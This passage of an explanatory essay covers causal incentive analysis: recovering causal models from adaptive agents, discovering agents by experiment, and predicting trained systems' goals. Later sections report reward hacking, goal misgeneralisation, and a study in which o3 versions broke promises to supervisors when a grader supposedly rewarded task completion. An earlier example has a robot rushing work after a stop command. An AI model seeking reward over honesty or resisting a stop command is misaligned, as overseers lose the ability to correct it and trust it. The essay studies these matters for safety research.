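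The researchers computed the simulated agents' decisions from the true model instead of training the agents. Each agent made the optimal decision, except that it chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. The simulation therefore shows that the recovery method tolerates random errors, but not that real systems adapt this well or that the method would work on an agent that kept making the same mistake.

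### Behaviour that contains the causal knowledge

These results are consistent with the claim that inferring incentives requires causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt show that the optimal policies, taken together, determine the answer to every interventional question about the variables upstream of the utility. A full record of those policies therefore contains the same information as a causal graph with its probabilities. An observer with this record can do without a graph drawn in advance only because they can compute the graph from the record.

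Critics doubt causal methods for AI safety because causal models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt suggest that a capable agent could be a source of such models. One difficulty is that the observer has to know that the agent's regret is low. Regret compares the agent with the best possible policy in each new environment, and working out that policy takes either a causal model or experiments in that environment. If the observer ran all those experiments, they could often read the causal structure directly from the results. Skipping them would mean trusting the agent's competence in situations where nobody has tested it.

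The interventions can also be impossible or unethical, such as giving every patient a disease. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to still reveal part of the graph, but their theorems require the agent to handle all of them.

Within its limits, the recovered model is enough to calculate value of information and value of control, and to determine response incentives except in special cases such as the fair bet and the rigged lottery. There are almost no instrumental control incentives to recover, because in an unmediated task only the utility itself can have one.

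### When the decision changes the environment

The grade predictor meets the no-mediation condition, but the content recommender doesn't, because its posts affect clicks partly by changing users' opinions. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, considers the condition a severe restriction, since many real AI applications involve mediation. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such tasks, because the condition mainly simplified the proofs.

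Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result for tasks where the agent's actions affect its environment. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), presents the recovery algorithm with a small example in which a decision D affects a variable B, which may or may not affect a variable A. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if D equals A and 0 otherwise.

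The observer fixes B at 0 with probability q and fixes A at 1 the rest of the time. The best decision changes from 1 to 0 at q = 5/7, which implies that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is fixed at 0. When B is fixed at 1, that probability is 0.1, so B affects A.

This arrow can create an instrumental control incentive. Suppose B copies the decision. The agent then does best by choosing 1, which scores 0.9 on average. If the agent still chose 1 but B took the value it would have had under the other choice, the score would fall to 0.3. The agent therefore has an incentive to control B, and an observer could discover this by watching the agent adapt.

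The workshop paper makes stronger assumptions than Richens and Everitt do, however. The agent must be exactly optimal, and no decision may be best for every combination of values of the utility's other direct causes. Above all, the observer must already know:

- which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities;
- what else directly causes those variables;
- all the arrows among these variables, including those into the utility.

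On platforms A and B, the posts directly affect both opinions and clicks. The platforms differ only in the arrow from opinions to clicks, which the observer must know before starting. The other assumption fails too, because polarising posts remain optimal on both platforms whatever anyone does to users' opinions. The algorithm can find arrows further downstream, but it can't tell platform A from platform B, the example that showed why knowing the outcomes of every policy is not enough.

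The requirement is weaker for repeated decisions, where the observer must know only the effects that a decision has within the same time step. The algorithm treats the previous decision as one more variable in the environment and recovers the effects that arrive one step later. If posts changed opinions only overnight, for example, the observer wouldn't need to know about this effect in advance. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that when an environment has several agents, a single agent that adapts optimally can be enough to recover the causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

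### New goals instead of new environments

An agent may also reveal what it knows by pursuing many goals in a single environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do affect the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

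A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, the policy determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

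√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. When P is 0.5 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.10 for an optimal agent and 0.14 for one with a failure rate of 50%.

The method again looks for the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot can push a door, which then opens with some unknown probability. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: the door opens more than k times in 50 pushes, or at most k times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first action. If it picks "more than k" for every k up to 34 and "at most k" from 35 onwards, the door must open about 70% of the time.

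Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. They also prove that even an optimal agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if it pursues only goals for the next state.

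The weakness of this result for inferring incentives is that it recovers only transition probabilities, which are the same on platforms A and B. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about a state made up of two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal using the joint probabilities of X and Y, which are almost always also consistent with Y causing X. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge the transition probabilities contain.

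*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. It covers agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. It also shows that even less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. Suppose a robot reaches identical junctions in two buildings, and must turn left in one and right in the other. To do well in both, it must arrive with different memories. If the correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the robot always reaches the junction, then falling short of the optimum by at most 0.1 in each building requires a minimum difference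 between its two distributions of memory states. Ignoring discounting, that minimum is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

This theorem covers only differences that require different actions. A recommender that should show polarising posts on both platforms doesn't need to remember which one it is on. Yamin and colleagues prove separately that an observer can approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities from an agent's memory, but only if the memory is also good enough to predict the values of a set of test goals about what happens next.

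### Causal beliefs from preferences

All these methods recover facts about the real environment, and they work because the agent is competent there. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) instead recovers what a decision-maker believes, whether or not it is true. It starts from the decision-maker's complete ranking of interventions, which include setting one or more of the variables that the model explains, and conditional plans of the form "if this is so, do A, otherwise do B".

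Halpern and Piermont show that if a decision-maker's ranking of interventions satisfies certain axioms, it matches a ranking by expected utility under some causal model, probability distribution and utility function. They also characterise when the causal model is unique. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) gives axioms under which preferences correspond to a unique causal graph.

An agent's indifference between two options can reveal its beliefs about causes. Suppose that in a particular situation, a central bank is indifferent between raising interest rates and raising them while also setting unemployment at 6%. This suggests that it believes the higher rates would lead to 6% unemployment anyway. The inference would fail if the bank didn't care about unemployment, because it would then be indifferent whatever it believed.

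This approach can distinguish the recommender's two possible platforms. We ask the recommender to compare polarising posts for users who are kept moderate with calm posts for users who are made extreme. A recommender whose model fits platform A predicts 1 click from either option, so it is indifferent. One whose model fits platform B predicts 2 clicks from the first and none from the second.

The ranking is so informative because it covers interventions on opinions as well as posts. The recommender ordinarily chooses only posts, so its behaviour can't reveal the ranking unless somebody gives it control over opinions too. Richens and colleagues add that such a ranking doesn't show whether the recommender's beliefs are correct, so it wouldn't identify a recommender on platform B that has platform A's model.

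## Is a causal diagram sufficient, and where does it come from?

A causal diagram is not enough to predict what an agent will do, even if every arrow in it is correct. It can rule incentives out, but we need the equations to tell whether the others exist and how strong they are. The usual criteria also assume that one agent makes one decision, and a diagram of the training environment doesn't show whether training has produced a system that pursues its reward. Designers know many of the arrows in a diagram because they built the system, and experiments can reveal others.

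### What the equations add

The graphical criteria show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. When half of all days are dry, a forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.3 to Mr Jones, while one that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.01. His diagram is the same in both cases, but a learner with little data might never discover that the less accurate forecast is useful.

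A diagram also shows only whether an agent could have an incentive to respond in some way, not how it will respond. So it can't show that an AI system will respond appropriately to commands, for instance by switching off when asked, which is what Everitt and colleagues want. Suppose a warehouse robot can see whether someone has given a stop command. In warehouse 1, it loses points if it moves after a command. In warehouse 2, the power goes off a minute after a command, and the robot keeps the points for whatever it has finished by then.

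| Robot's decision | No command | Command in warehouse 1 | Command in warehouse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| Rush | 4 | −10 | 3 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both warehouses have the same diagram, in which the command affects the decision, and the command and the decision affect the points. The robot has a response incentive for the command in both warehouses. But the best policy is to stop on command in warehouse 1 and to rush on command in warehouse 2.

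Even with the equations, it isn't obvious how to measure the strength of an instrumental control incentive, and Everitt and colleagues leave this open. One possible measure is the drop from 10 clicks to 6 in the content recommender example. But such a drop can occur even if the recommender would still choose polarising posts if they had no effect on opinions, so we can't tell from its size whether the recommender chooses them because of that effect.

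### The arrows that designers know

The designers of an AI system choose many of the arrows in its causal diagram. A university decides whether its grade predictor sees an applicant's high school, and therefore whether the diagram has an information link from school to prediction. A company that writes the formula for its recommender's reward knows which variables enter it. Arrows that describe society are harder to determine, because the university can't tell from the code whether race affects which school a student attends.

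A designer can also draw every arrow correctly and still leave out something that matters. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. Its diagram has no path from the user's influenced opinions to the reward, so the diagram admits no incentive to control those opinions. But if the company trains the click predictor on users whom earlier polarising posts made extreme, the recommender may show polarising posts anyway. If polarising posts instead left users moderate, a retrained predictor would expect fewer clicks from them than from calm posts, and the recommender would switch to calm posts. Its policy therefore adapts to how posts influence opinions, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence.

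Kenton and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the rule that determines a variable's value from its direct causes. In the recommender example, the mechanism for opinions affects the mechanism for predicted clicks, because the company fits the predictor to data from real users. An ordinary diagram shows neither mechanism. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical criteria only if no mechanism except the agent's own policy depends on other mechanisms. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many cases, but the recommender's designers would have to check where the click predictor's data came from.

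### Discovering agents by experiment

Experiments can reveal arrows that designers don't know about. They can also show which variables are decisions and which are utilities, so the analyst doesn't have to assume this. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

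Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up in the square it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The experimenter can change the ice and the location of the cheese, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

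| Mouse goes where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

To test for an arrow from V to W, the experimenter changes V, holds every variable and mechanism except V and W fixed, and checks whether W changes. A mouse that wants cheese will change its policy whenever the experimenter changes only the mechanism for position or only the mechanism for cheese, so the test reveals arrows from both mechanisms to the mouse's policy.

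Two further tests show what the mouse cares about:

- The experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse no longer adapts to the location of the cheese, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice could achieve.

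The algorithm therefore labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as an ordinary chance node. It recovers the diagram we would have drawn if we had known what the mouse wanted.

The same procedure would distinguish the two recommender platforms that have identical outcomes under every policy, because the experimenter can change users' opinions without changing the posts. No policy of the recommender can do this.

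Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, the experimenter must be able to change how any variable depends on its direct causes, in any way, and the agents must know about every change and respond optimally to it. These conditions are hard to meet outside a simulation.

The agent must also have a chance to adapt, so we have to decide what counts as the agent. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat is an agent only in combination with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems. A policy frozen after training doesn't adapt to new consequences of its actions, but the training process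 would have produced a different policy if its actions had had those consequences during training. Such experiments may therefore require retraining the system after every change.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The method takes a list of variables as given, and different lists can lead to different decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which somebody then builds and which may or may not give correct readings.

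| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

None of these models is wrong. If people measured temperature on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint sees only that the new scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer looks like the decision. A modeller who leaves out correctness sees that the designer adapts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so they treat the thermometer as the goal.

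Someone analysing incentives risks mistaking a means for an end. An experimenter who left the cheese out of the causal diagram in the mouse example would conclude that the mouse wanted to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. Predictions based on that conclusion would be correct until somebody moved the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include the things they are concerned about and the ways an agent could influence them. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. The variables should be logically independent, so a model shouldn't contain both the number of clicks and whether there were more than five, because nobody could set the first to 10 and the second to "no". Finally, modellers should keep policies separate from individual decisions. Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as an ordinary decision node in their diagrams of agents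 whose actions a supervisor can override. Readers could take the arrow into that node to mean that the agent observes the override before acting, but only the choice of policy takes overrides into account.

### The actor and the critic

The four criteria apply to diagrams with a single decision. According to Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*, such diagrams are adequate for supervised learning and for choosing a whole policy in a Markov decision process. They can mislead when a system has several parts that adapt to one another.

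In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor uses these predictions to choose one. Suppose the tutor is such a system, in the school whose staff use any test questions it has written. The critic learns to predict a score of 70 for teaching and 90 for writing easy questions, so the actor writes easy questions. If the staff stopped using its questions, the critic would learn to predict 50 for writing them, and the actor would switch to teaching. The actor therefore behaves as if it wanted to control the difficulty of the test.

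But it doesn't meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's utility as the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic makes this prediction before the actor chooses, so no path leads from the action through the test to the actor's utility. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its prediction, not the size of the reward. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because of this kind of system. In one apparently reasonable diagram, only the critic is an agent, and the criteria then rule out any incentive to influence the state or the reward.

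The experimental method of Kenton and colleagues produces a diagram with two agents, and the criteria for a single agent don't apply to it. An analyst can also use a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent with the reward as its utility. This diagram has a path from the action through the test to the score, and it admits an instrumental control incentive on both the test and the score. But the analyst has to understand how the system's two parts work together to know that this simplification is right. Kenton and colleagues say researchers still need a concept for the influence two agents exert jointly.

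### Several decisions and several agents

Analysts can sometimes reduce a problem with many decisions to a single-decision problem. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this, each with a drawback.

One option is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. This works only if there is one agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. Suppose a recommender chooses posts in the morning and in the evening, and opinions change too slowly for evening posts to affect any clicks by changing opinions. The combined diagram admits an incentive to control opinions, but doesn't show that it belongs only to the morning decision.

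The alternative is to analyse one decision and assume that all other policies stay fixed, which can fail because other agents may adapt. Suppose a seller offers a used car for £4,000. Half of such cars are good, worth £8,000 to the buyer and £6,000 to the seller. The rest are bad, worth £2,000 to the buyer and nothing to the seller.

| What the seller knows | Buyer's response | Seller's average gain |
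|---|---|---|
| Not whether the car is good | buys, because the car is worth £5,000 on average | £1,000 |
| Whether the car is good, but the buyer is unaware of this | buys any car on offer, and the seller offers only bad ones | £2,000 |
| Whether the car is good, and the buyer is aware of this | refuses, because only a bad car would be on offer | £0 |

Knowing the car's quality is worth £1,000 to the seller if the buyer's policy is fixed, but costs the seller £1,000 if the buyer adapts. Everitt and colleagues note that information can have negative value when there are several agents. It never does for a single agent, who is free to ignore it.

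According to Kenton and colleagues, the criteria for a single decision remain valid if no other mechanism adapts to the change under consideration. Researchers have also extended the criterion for value of information to a single agent with several decisions. The extended criterion is complete for chance nodes if the agent has sufficient recall, meaning it can work out its decision rules one after another without circular dependencies. Other work covers agents that forget. For the remaining incentive concepts, Everitt and colleagues leave general definitions and criteria that cover several decisions and agents to future work.

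Agents that share a goal cause a separate difficulty for the experimental method. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. The algorithm groups decisions by the utility they serve, so it assigns all of the human's and the robot's decisions to one agent. An analyst who relied on its output would miss that the robot doesn't know what the human wants.

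### Agents that treat their choices as evidence

So far, we have assumed that an agent evaluates a decision by its effects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory instead evaluates a decision by how good the news of having made it would be. A causal reasoner compares E[U | do(D = d)] across the possible decisions d, while an evidential reasoner compares E[U | D = d].

The two formulas usually agree in a causal influence diagram. Mr Jones's decision depends only on what he observes and perhaps on a coin toss. Once he has seen the forecast, he learns nothing more about the weather from his decision to water, so the formulas give the same result. They can differ if something the agent doesn't observe is related to both its decision and its utility.

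Suppose a developer tests a copy of an AI system and gives the original a computing budget worth 10 points if the copy works honestly. The original then chooses between honest work and a shortcut worth 1 point, without knowing the test result. The copy makes the same choice as the original 90% of the time.

- A causal reasoner takes the shortcut. The test is over, so the shortcut adds 1 point whatever the budget is.
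- An evidential reasoner works honestly. Honest work is evidence that the copy was honest too, so it goes with an expected 9 points. The shortcut goes with 1 point plus a 10% chance of the budget, or 2 points in total.

No arrow leads from the original's decision to the budget, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the budget. The evidential reasoner still gives up a point as if it could secure the budget by being honest. An analyst could predict this by modelling the decision as a choice of policy. The policy affects the copy's behaviour in the test, so the diagram then has a path from the policy to the budget.

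Kenton and colleagues discuss a related case with two agents. One company decides whether to publish the technical details of its phone, while another decides whether to make accessories for it. Published details make accessories more profitable, and accessories help the phone sell. The accessory maker has to decide before it sees what the phone company does, so the phone company's decision can't affect phone sales. But if the accessory maker knows that the phone company has a policy of openness, that policy can affect sales.

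A diagram that includes the mechanisms shows this influence, but the algorithm's assumptions exclude agents that exploit it. The algorithm therefore labels the phone company's decision and sales as chance nodes, as if the company weren't an agent. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility through their policy, which may depend on how the agents are trained. Evolution strategies, which reward whole policies, would favour honesty in the developer's test if the system couldn't tell the test from the real task, because honest policies would get the budget and dishonest ones wouldn't. A system could thus act like an evidential reasoner without having considered a theory of decision-making.

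### Rewarded behaviour and learned goals

The theory assumes that an agent maximises its utility, but a trained system may not pursue its reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, and those computations need not represent reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits Alexander Turner with the point that a model can consistently take high-reward actions without any concept of reward.

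Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Addictive drugs show why this condition matters. They are highly rewarding, but somebody who foresees the addiction can refuse the first dose, so the drug never reinforces the habit of taking it. A system whose current goals lead it to avoid certain rewards may likewise never learn to seek them.

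A system can also exploit its reward without seeking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that reasoning. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, as when it could cheat on a programming task but might refrain only because it expects a grader to notice.

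In goal misgeneralisation, a system performs well in training but has learned a different goal from the intended one. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

This is consistent with the theory of incentives. While the coin is always in the same place, seeing it has no value of information, and running to the right without looking is an optimal policy. A correct analysis of the training environment would therefore find no incentive to respond to the coin. It would be a mistake to expect the agent to have the incentives that its reward would create in a new environment where the coin can be anywhere.

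### Measuring whether models seek reward

It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it pursues the approval of its grader, the process that scores its outputs, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of the model on invented documents with opposite content. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

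The researchers use documents because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test. The experiment resembles the one with the mouse, in which Kenton and colleagues would change how the utility depends on the outcome and see whether the agent adapts. Højmark and colleagues change only what the model believes about that dependence.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

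| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also tested preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

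These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes is rewarded, but not that it always does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model may think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

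One explanation for such differences is the variety of tasks in training. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is diverse enough. Some simple numbers show how this could work. Suppose every round of training multiplies by 1.1 the weight of each way of thinking that would have earned the reward. A specialised habit works on one type of task and starts with a weight of 1. Reward-seeking works on every type but starts with a weight of one in a million. Here are the weights after 200 rounds in total:

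| Types of task | Rounds for each type | Weight of each specialised habit | Weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 million | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 14,000 | 190 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 190 |

With ten types of task, reward-seeking outweighs all the specialised habits combined, although the total amount of training is the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research hopes these measurements will help test the arguments about such pressures, since those arguments have so far been mostly qualitative.

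### Predicting a trained system from its incentives

To predict a trained system's behavior, an analyst needs a diagram with the right utility node. For the agent in the video game, the utility is being at the right-hand end of the level. For a reward-seeking language model, it is the grader's approval, and the arrows into it represent what the model believes the grader looks at. If the model believes that the grader sees only whether the task is complete, the diagram's only path from honesty to approval runs through the task, so the model has an incentive to keep a promise to its supervisor only if doing so helps complete the task. If the model believes that no grader is present, there may be no approval to pursue, and the diagram no longer predicts what the model will do.

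A diagram with the training reward as its utility instead shows what training can reinforce. Designers can use it to remove an incentive for a behaviour before training starts, as in the programming experiment where the model had no incentive to write easy tests for its own later benefit. The behaviour may still appear, either because the model has already learned it from other tasks or as a side effect of something else that training rewards.
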